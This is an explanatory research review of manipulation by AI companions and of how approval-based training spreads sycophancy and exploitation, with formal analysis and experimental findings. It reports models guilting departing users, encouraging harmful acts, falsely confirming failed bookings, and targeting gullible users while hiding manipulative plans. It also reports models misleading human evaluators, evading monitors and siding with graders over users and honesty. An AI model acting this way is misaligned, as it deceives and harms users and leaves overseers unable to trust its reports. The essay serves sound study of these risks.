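Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an AI character, and many earn more the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these characters reply when a user tries to leave. In each test, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with the character and then said goodbye. The researchers ran this test 200 times on each of six apps. Two of the researchers classified the replies and agreed almost perfectly.

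On five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies used emotional manipulation. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 27 percent on Character.ai and 14 percent on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, had none. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other characters claimed to need the user, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

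To test whether these replies keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. The other tactics produced between 0.93 and 1.59 messages. People who stayed for the "one more thing" were curious, but they didn't expect to enjoy the conversation any more than people who got a neutral reply. Other tactics made people angry, and some wrote back to complain.

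The participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the experiment doesn't quite show the companion overcoming a person's own wish to leave. But the researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back, and in 75 percent of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite. Each lost a minute or so, which is a small harm unless it happens every night.

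In a further experiment, people read one of these replies and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 for a neutral reply and 74 for the one in which the companion grabs the user's arm. The "one more thing" reply averaged 43, no different from neutral, even though people recognized it as more manipulative. Luguri and Strahilevitz saw a similar contrast between subtle and aggressive designs. If a developer rewarded long conversations and penalized lost customers, training would tend to remove replies like the arm grab but keep ones like "one more thing."

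Other work suggests that real users meet such tactics in long relationships too. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults with current or former AI partners, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed users to keep talking and asked users to care for them, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The study is too small to show how common these tactics are. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) audits the interface outside the chat in five popular companion apps and reports substantial dark patterns and widespread game-like features.

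### What people notice

User ratings might help correct these tactics if users recognized and disliked them, but Shi and colleagues found that users don't always do so. They showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral reply. The participants readily spotted replies that pretended to have authority, pushed a product or pried into private matters. They often missed flattery and excessive politeness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour. A smaller group accepted or even preferred replies they had recognized as manipulative, because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. If a model were trained on users' choices between two answers, that preference would reward the manipulative one.

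In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that used scripted dark patterns. Participants could flag anything manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged a dark pattern. They flagged sycophancy 4 percent of the time and followed the advice that came with it 77 percent of the time. Everyone in the experiment saw dark patterns, so we don't know how many would have followed the same advice without the flattery. Short warnings when a pattern appeared cut compliance from 72 to 54 percent, although people still flagged very little.

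### From web patterns to approval signals

Many of the biases that shops exploit have a counterpart in conversation. The first two columns of the table below list patterns and biases from Mathur and colleagues. The other two columns are analogies, and none of these audits tested whether the signals in the last column rewarded the behaviour.

| Pattern on a website | Bias it uses | Counterpart in conversation | Signal that would reward it |
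|---|---|---|---|
| "Only 2 left in stock" | Scarcity: people value what may soon be gone | A companion has "one more thing" to tell a user who is leaving | Messages sent after the goodbye |
| "35 people bought this today" | Bandwagon effect: people value what others value | An assistant tells the investor that many successful people backed their friends early | A thumbs-up for reassurance |
| A refusal button worded to shame the user | Framing: wording changes the decision | A companion treats leaving as unkind | Longer conversations |
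| An extra item already in the basket | Default effect: people keep what they are given | An assistant changes the meaning of a text while fixing its grammar | A thumbs-up for a polished draft |
| A fee revealed at the last step | Sunk cost: people continue because of what they have already put in | A companion reminds a user of everything they have shared | Return visits or a renewed subscription |

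Sycophancy has no row because a fixed web page cannot agree with a visitor's opinions. The six biases that Mathur and colleagues use don't include confirmation bias, the one most obviously involved when an assistant congratulates the investor. An auditor who applied a web taxonomy to chatbots unchanged would miss it.

### Why an audit can't identify the cause

An audit can show that a tactic is present, but not that training on approval caused it. When a companion chatbot begs a user to stay, the company may have instructed it to keep people talking. On Character.ai, where users create the characters, a user may have written a clingy one. The model could also have learned how abandoned lovers talk from novels in its pretraining data, or approval or engagement signals could have taught it to plead. The message could be identical in every case. A company can also tell an assistant to target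 a weakness that a customer has disclosed, the problem that *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) addresses.

Kran and colleagues go too far when they write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. Their test shows that the models favour those products, but this could be a side effect of the training data. De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulation in Flourish and take this as a sign that a company's aims shape its app's behaviour. That is plausible, but Flourish differs from the other five apps in its purpose and business model, and may well differ in its instructions and training.

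An auditor would need to compare the same model before and after training to link a tactic to that training. Suppose a companion chatbot's base policy answered 10 percent of goodbyes with a plea to stay, and the trained version answered 37 percent that way under the same instructions. Training would be the likely cause. The auditor would still have to find out what the developer had rewarded, since thumbs-up ratings, longer conversations and imitation of romantic dialogue could each produce such an increase.

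## Under what conditions does optimizing approval increase exploitation?

Comparing a model before and after training can show that a tactic has spread, but to predict which tactics will spread, we need to know how training changes the base policy. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact condition for this, much as Gabaix and Laibson did for hidden prices. Training makes a behaviour more common when the answers that show it are overrepresented among high-scoring answers. The size of the change depends on how common the behaviour was in the base policy and on the optimization pressure. Strong pressure can make a behaviour less common when weak pressure makes it more common, or the reverse.

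### How optimization reweights answers

For a prompt x, the distribution of answers that best balances a high average score against drift from the base policy is

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x).

As before, r is the score and β is the optimization pressure. Z(x) is the average of e^(β·r) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To check that no other distribution does better, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the developer's objective, E[r] − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π_base). The objective becomes

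(1/β)·log Z(x) − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π*).

The choice of π doesn't affect the first term. The second is a penalty that disappears only when π equals π*.

Optimization multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its score. If one answer scores d points more than another, the odds of giving it rather than the other rise by a factor of e^(β·d).

Here is an example with invented numbers. A woman wants to borrow as much as the bank will lend her for a house because she believes house prices never fall. In the base policy, 20 percent of answers affirm her belief and 80 percent correct it. Affirming answers score 1.0 and correcting answers score 0.5. At a pressure of 2, the odds of affirmation grow by a factor of e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7, from 1:4 to 2.7:4, so about 40 percent of answers now affirm her belief. At a pressure of 4, the factor is about 7.4 and the share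 is about 65 percent.

If 1 percent of the base policy's answers had affirmed her belief, the same scores and a pressure of 2 would have raised that share to only about 2.7 percent. An answer that the base policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

Developers can choose much higher pressures than 2 or 4. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses a drift penalty of 0.005, which is a pressure of 200 in this notation. But the formula multiplies pressure by a difference in scores, and reward models score on different scales, so the same pressure can have different effects with different reward models. A real training run also stops before it reaches the ideal distribution, so a setting of 200 doesn't mean the model has moved as far as the formula predicts.

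### The covariance condition

Let g(x, y) be any number that someone could measure in an answer, such as 1 if it affirms a false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g under the optimized policy is E_base[g · e^(β·r)] / Z. Since Z is itself E_base[e^(β·r)], subtracting the base policy's average of g leaves

change in g = Cov_base(g, e^(β·r)) / Z.

The covariance is positive when answers with more of the behaviour tend to have larger weights. Shapira and colleagues apply the formula to sycophancy, but the theorem covers any behaviour that can be measured on a bounded scale. g could be the number of compliments in an answer, or whether a companion chatbot asks a departing user to stay.

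Biologists call this relationship the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive it for language models in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and use it to explain what they call trait hitchhiking. A behaviour that the reward doesn't target can spread because it happens to occur in answers that score well for another reason. If the base policy's clearest answers are also its most flattering, raters who care only about clarity will still make the model more flattering.

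For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the formula becomes

change in share = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the behaviour's share of the base policy, m₁ is the average of e^(β·r) among the answers that show it, and m₀ is the same average among the rest. The behaviour spreads if m₁ is larger than m₀. The affirming answers grew so little from a base of 1 percent because the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.01 when p is 1 percent, compared with 0.16 when p is 20 percent. Optimization therefore has few affirming answers to amplify in a model that reliably corrects a false belief, whatever the user thinks.

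Supervised fine-tuning and preference training can both contribute to sycophancy, since fine-tuning sets the starting share p and preference training then acts on it. This helps with a dispute over which stage is the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) points out that OLMo 3, a model with a published training recipe, saw 17 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as answer pairs in preference training. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the same model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training. The increase didn't require human raters. A GPT model judged some of OLMo 3's answer pairs, and in others the preferred and rejected answers simply came from different models.

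When the pressure is weak, e^(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r, and the condition simplifies further:

change in share ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (reward gap).

The reward gap is the average score of answers that show the behaviour minus the average score of those that don't. For the house buyer, the gap is 0.5, so a pressure of 0.1 should raise the affirming share by 0.8 percentage points. The full formula gives almost exactly the same result.

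### When exploitation starts only past a threshold

The reward gap compares average rewards, whereas e^(β·r) gives disproportionate weight to the highest-scoring answers. As the optimization pressure β rises, a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh all the others, so a behaviour can become more common even if its reward gap is negative.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine in ten affirming answers are crude flattery and score 0. The tenth tells a moving story about a family who borrowed everything they could and got rich, and it scores 3. Correcting answers still score 0.5. Affirming answers now average 0.3, so the reward gap is −0.2, and weak optimization makes affirmation rarer. It rises above its original share only if

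0.9 + 0.1·e^(3β) > e^(0.5β),

which happens when the pressure β exceeds about 0.37.

| Pressure | Share of answers that affirm her belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 20% |
| 0.2 | 19.7% |
| 0.37 | 20% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 79% |

A developer who tested the model after light training would see a tiny improvement and have no reason to expect what happens with more training. The kind of affirmation also changes. At a pressure of 2, crude flattery falls from 18 percent of all answers to under 2 percent, and the moving story rises from 2 percent to 77 percent.

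Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which rare but excellent corrections reverse an early rise in affirmation. So a developer can't predict from the reward gap alone whether strong optimization will increase or decrease affirmation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a similar turning point, a "hacking threshold" past which selecting harder for a flawed score lowers the true quality of answers.

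Best-of-N selection follows a related rule. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than y. Then

change in g = N · Cov_base(g, U^(N−1)).

Best-of-N selection depends only on how answers rank, so the moving story would gain nothing from scoring 300 instead of 3. In the same example, drawing three answers and returning the best one cuts the share of affirming answers from 20 to 6.5 percent, because a correction usually beats crude flattery. With more draws, the story turns up more often, so the share passes 20 percent again at twelve draws and reaches 73 percent at 64. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), whether best-of-N finds a rare exploit depends on how often the base policy produces it and on the number of draws.

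### From raters' choices to the reward gap

A reward model learns its scores from comparisons, and only comparisons between an affirming answer and a correcting one can create a gap between the two groups. Shapira and colleagues call these mixed pairs. If raters choose the affirming answer 60 percent of the time, the standard formula for reward models implies that it scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, more than the correction. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average of these implied differences:

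B(x) = average over mixed pairs of log[P / (1 − P)],

where P is the probability that raters prefer the affirming answer. If the raters' choices fit the formula perfectly, B equals the reward gap.

It may seem that the gap must be positive whenever raters usually prefer affirmation, but this isn't so. Suppose that nine in ten affirming answers to the house buyer beat any correction 60 percent of the time. The tenth also tells her not to bother with insurance, and raters choose it over a correction only 1 percent of the time. Overall, raters prefer affirmation in 54 percent of comparisons. But the average is

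B = 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09,

so the reward model scores affirmation lower on average. A few crushing defeats outweigh many narrow wins.

The same arithmetic can also give the opposite result. If nine in ten affirming answers win 40 percent of their comparisons with corrections and the tenth wins 99 percent, raters prefer correction in 54 percent of all comparisons but still create a positive gap for affirmation. A developer who only counts which kind of answer wins more often could therefore get the direction of the gap wrong.

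Real choices rarely fit the formula perfectly, so the statistic and the gap can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues prove that a large enough B rules this out. For example, if the raters' true preferences and the reward model's predictions all lie between 10 and 90 percent, and the predictions for mixed pairs are off by two percentage points on average, the gap must be positive once B exceeds about 0.22, which corresponds to a consistent split of about 56 to 44.

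### Why raters might favour affirmation

Raters may favor agreement because they enjoy a supportive answer or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared beliefs cause the most bias when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the person who made the mistake also judges whether the answer was right to correct it. Users who give a thumbs-up are always rating answers to their own prompts.

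Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, provide some indirect evidence. They graded how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons, then calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers from competing models. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries to study diverse values.

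| Type of claim by the user | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, voters in Chatbot Arena strongly preferred the answer that agreed with the user. They also favored agreement more when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8), whereas the crowdworkers in HH-RLHF did the opposite. This is roughly what the conjecture would predict if most voters were judging answers to their own questions. It isn't a clean test, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, and the overall margin was largest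 in HH-RLHF.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters' working conditions matter too. Paid annotators may have to read about abuse, violence or self-harm, in the prompts they rate or in other tasks for the same employer. The hypothesis is that sustained strain makes people prefer answers that validate a user immediately and unconditionally.

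Suppose strain affects 20 percent of ratings and makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the affirming answer. If they would otherwise have been evenly split, the overall preference for that answer rises from 50 to 53 percent, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions won't bring it back down. The reward model then scores the affirming answer about 0.12 higher. At a pressure of 4, that difference would raise the affirming share for the house buyer from 20 to about 29 percent, even if affirming and correcting answers would otherwise have scored the same.

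Shared conditions would also make such a shift hard to detect. In a hypothetical example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Their ratings are then only as informative as those of about 48 independent people. There is no direct evidence yet that strain biases preference ratings. Most of what is known about annotators' strain comes from content moderation, and linking strain to their preferences would require the companies' records.

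### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues compared the rewards for agreeing with a user and for correcting a mistake on factual questions. In each prompt, the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with three public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The rate was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

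They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They generated answers with a different model and applied best-of-N selection separately to the prompts with positive and negative gaps. As N grew, sycophancy rose in the positive group and fell in the negative group, as the theory predicts. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. This is weaker evidence, because they did not measure gaps in the reward used for that training.

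The 30 to 40 percent figure might partly reflect style. To get agreeing answers, the researchers instructed the model to support the user, which could have made those answers warmer or more assertive, and they did not control for length or sentiment. The reward models were also fairly small and old.

Newer reward models can also favor a user's wrong answer over the correct one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public leaderboard. It kept only the questions for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion, so ignorance can't explain the errors that followed. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the four newer models favored it in between 24 and 58 percent of cases, and the older model did so in 63 percent.

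Fein and colleagues also found a bias unrelated to agreement. When a correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models were on average 22.6 percent less accurate at picking it over a wrong answer. By the covariance condition, training on such scores should make a model sound more confident. That would matter for the house buyer, because an honest answer about future house prices has to admit uncertainty, and people tend to trust confident advice.

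A reward model that scores correction higher on most prompts doesn't protect users on the rest. The condition applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt includes the whole conversation so far. If a user's earlier messages reveal that she responds well to flattery, the gap may be positive for her and negative for nearly everyone else. The ideal optimized policy would then flatter her and correct the others, the kind of targeting Williams and colleagues observed in training. An assistant may need only the chat history to find such users, whereas the hotel needed outside data to find its naive guests.

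### Where real training departs from the theory

Shapira and colleagues obtain these results by assuming unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to learn from all of them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. In practice, a reward model learns from limited data and may give high scores to unusual answers that no rater would have liked. Training can reinforce those answers too, so a model may learn a harmful habit that doesn't come from human bias.

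The theory also treats every prompt separately, and an experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different training runs, the hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time. When tested with wrong hints, models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost all of them. Models trained on less reliable hints, or none, were hardly swayed.

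Following a wrong hint gets no reward, so a policy optimized separately for each prompt would follow wrong hints less often than before. But a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and this one learned to follow hints because doing so increased its reward on average.

The Price equation still tracked the change, with final estimates within 0.033 of the measured values, because it uses the probabilities that training actually produced. This also means it can't forecast changes, since it requires the model from before and after each update.

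Training on approval could teach an assistant to agree with users even when they are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may have good reason to reward agreement, but the model may learn to associate agreement with reward in general. A house buyer who believes that prices never fall might then be told she is right because thousands of other users, who were right about something else, liked hearing so. This could happen even if every rater who saw the buyer's prompt preferred a correction, so comparing the rewards for agreement and correction on prompts with false beliefs would not be enough to rule it out.

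### When a reward gap amounts to exploitation

The covariance condition predicts which behaviours will spread, but not whether they harm anyone. A positive gap for affirming answers is good on prompts where the user is right. To predict exploitation specifically, g would have to mark exploitative answers, which someone would first have to identify.

Approval records alone may not reveal whether a user's judgment is biased. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about people who repeatedly choose between options and learn from the outcomes. For example, an investor who mistakes one bad result in five for a good one will think a fund that succeeds half the time succeeds 60 percent of the time. If she misjudges her other funds in the same way, she will behave exactly like an unbiased investor whose funds really are that good. Someone who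 sees only their choices cannot tell the two investors apart, however long they watch.

This proof covers a fixed bias and concerns sequences of choices, not ratings. Confirmation bias is easier to detect because it depends on what the person already believes. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can expose it by making the person's favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person gives up on that option, while a biased one discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. But this requires an experiment on the user. A developer who has only thumbs-up ratings has a harder problem, since the same ratings could come from people who were well served and from people who mistakenly thought they were.

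## Has exploitation emerged in training experiments?

Exploitation has emerged in training experiments, though the clearest cases involve simulated users. In those experiments, a model that had mostly behaved well learned to encourage drug use, lie about failed bookings and single out the few users who would reward it for harmful advice. The effect was milder in tests with human evaluators, where training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing without making the model right more often.

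### Repeated training on thumbs

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate its users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the material for 128,000 opening situations. Another model, usually a second copy of Llama, rated the assistant's replies as the user might. The assistant gave only one or two replies per conversation.

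In each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated ones thumbs-down. They updated the model to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down ones less likely, then used the updated model for the next round. They stopped when the ratings levelled off. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, trains on individually rated answers, so it suits the feedback developers get from users.

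The original model caused few problems apart from some bad advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Training can't amplify a behaviour that never appears, as the covariance condition implies and a simulation by Soubki and colleagues confirmed. But a rare behaviour can grow quickly over repeated rounds, because each round starts from the result of the last. If every round tripled the odds of a behaviour found in one answer in a thousand, its share would reach about 20 percent after five rounds and 98 percent after ten. In the actual experiments, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme.

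### What the model learned in four settings

In the therapy setting, simulated users told a chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, steal or hurt someone. They liked replies that supported the desire. The model stopped mentioning the consequences and started encouraging the users, sometimes with tips on how to do it.

The booking assistant's tool always failed, but users could not see the failure and disliked being told about it. The model learned to falsely confirm bookings. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather, and to ask for more details as if it had not yet tried to book.

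In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. If a user went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. Training therefore rewarded the model for changing what users did as well as what they thought of its answers. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and a much larger share of users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

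In the last setting, politics, the model inferred users' opinions from their questions and learned to agree strongly with them, even when the opinions were extreme.

Only some of this is exploitation in the sense used here. The therapy and advice settings come closest, because the model relied on users' short-sightedness and the users would probably regret the result. The false booking confirmation didn't exploit a bias, since it would have fooled anyone. Agreeing with a person's politics is sycophantic, but it is hard to say whether it leaves them worse off by their own standards.

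Harmful behaviour also rose when Williams and colleagues repeated the training with models of up to 27 billion parameters from Google's Gemma-2 family.

### Two users in a hundred

So far, every simulated user had rewarded harmful answers. That is plausible for the booking error, which nobody could see, but not for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth. So Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into two groups. Gameable users, whose backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The others, whose backgrounds suggested independence, rewarded good advice.

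When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them, while behaving well with almost everyone else. Two users could describe the same problem in nearly the same words and get opposite advice because their backgrounds differed by a few words about their character. The model also learned to target gameable users when their backgrounds did not say they were gullible but other details set them apart.

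A model that can tell the two groups apart earns the highest score by targeting, because it can please all 100 users by encouraging only the two. If it had to treat everyone alike, the 98 well-judged ratings would outweigh the two bad ones, since encouraging everyone would displease 98 users and encouraging nobody would displease two.

Williams and colleagues also let a model write out its reasoning before it answered. They had trained it with 10 percent gameable users and had not rewarded any written reasoning. In its reasoning, the model almost always presented the harmful answer as good for the user. It often proposed to deceive or manipulate the user for the user's own benefit, but did not mention this plan in its reply. This reasoning is not enough to establish whether the model planned anything, even though it appears to show intent, because what a model writes before answering may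 not be what produces the answer.

### Why safety data and filtering did not fix it

A developer would normally include safety training. Williams and colleagues tried this with two public datasets of safer and less safe answers, but it made little difference in the therapy setting, even when those datasets supplied 75 percent of the training examples.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini to screen the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a list of written principles, a five-point scale with a low cut-off, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Screening often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. This is harder to catch, because a user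 who has decided against the trip may never learn that the booking failed, while one with a false confirmation will find out at the airport.

In the therapy and politics settings, the screen removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model learned to give harmful answers from the borderline ones that remained. In the bookings and advice settings, the screen failed to remove much of the harmful behaviour. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk in current training, where penalizing the cheating that a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

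Existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reliably reveal the problem either. Scores often stayed the same after training, even when all the training users were gameable. The therapy model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety data improved some models' benchmark scores, but those models still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

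The harmful behaviour spread to new topics within a training setting, and often to other settings. General tests of flattery or offensive language can still miss it because they contain few people who resemble the gameable therapy users. Another language model could recognize the open encouragement when it read conversations like those from training, but it was worse at spotting a nudge away from booking.

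### Tests with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on approval can lead it to mislead real people. They used tasks with known answers, so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

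For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and another with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs to do the same for code. They saw that their evaluators mostly ran two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

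Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but approval rose, and so did mistakes:

| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they approved |
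|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Readers in the first row ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. In programming, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount while correctness barely changed. This implies that virtually all the extra approval went to programs that didn't work.

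The reading models got better at defending wrong answers. They argued consistently for one answer, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from one answer to the other, and they invented more plausible evidence. One cited statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics had convinced them. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed 27 percent of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's attempt passed 58 percent, and its mistake was much easier to find.

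Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. The increase in errors also wasn't limited to a few gullible people, since between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the case, made more errors after the model's training. The flawed reward is the likely cause, because when Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

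The models were trained on other people's ratings, or on a stand-in for them, but the ways of arguing they learned also worked on these evaluators. That makes the study better evidence about people than any simulation. The programming result is weaker because the researchers chose a reward that copied a known weakness in how evaluators check code. All the evaluators also had limited time, and they would presumably have made fewer mistakes with an hour to read the passage.

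Wen and colleagues show that approval training can teach a model to exploit the shortcuts people take when they check an answer. They did not test whether it can lead people into decisions they later regret. A wrong judgment did readers in their study little harm, since they earned $1.50 for it instead of $3.

### Winning sales, votes and attention

Companies may also train models directly for commercial success. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds, who each chose a favourite and explained why. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning message, and another also taught it to predict the audience's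 comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

Most of the trained models did better with the simulated audience than their original versions, and most also made more false or harmful statements. One product description did not say what a watch case was made of. The original model left the material out, the model trained on winners called it "high-quality", and the model that also learned from comments said it was silicone. A post about a bombing raised the reported number of deaths from at least 78 to 80.

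The study's headline figures are easy to misread. The reported 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media is a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of one model's posts. Under the same training, the other model's disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent of posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3-point gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in misrepresentation, but these come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent, from 2.28 to 2.41 percent of pitches. For elections, the summary pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

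Training Qwen on winning sales pitches raised its rate of misrepresentation from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, but the trained model won almost exactly half of its contests with the original, as an untrained copy would have. This result doesn't fit easily with the view that models become more successful by becoming less honest. Training may have made Qwen's pitches more like typical advertising without making them more persuasive.

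El and Zou checked one result with people. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. This shows that training for a simulated audience can carry over to a real one. The trained descriptions may also have been better in honest ways, so the result doesn't show that false claims won people over. Under 3 percent of pitches contained misrepresentation, so false claims are unlikely to account for much of the gain.

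### Learning what the grader rewards

The models described so far could have learned separate habits, such as inventing statistics or praising a bad idea. A model might instead learn a general strategy of predicting what its grader (whatever scores its answers in training) will reward, and then doing that. Such a model could exploit a rater's weakness even if training had never rewarded it for doing so, as long as it had learned about the weakness.

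A reward-seeking model is hard to tell from a helpful one, since both give the same answer whenever the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates them by changing what a model believes. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and the other's stated the reverse. If each copy then adopts the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader over the user. The researchers did not put this information in the prompt because a capable model might recognize a test.

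They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership, the results changed much less over the run.

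In another test, with higher stakes, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time when the documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when they stated that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late version had already broken its promise close to 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so the change in its behaviour came from learning that honesty would be rewarded.

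Attempts to find the same effect elsewhere have had mixed results. Højmark and colleagues found that after training taught gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on tests, its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the o3 result with versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this strategy, and why only some runs do is an open question.

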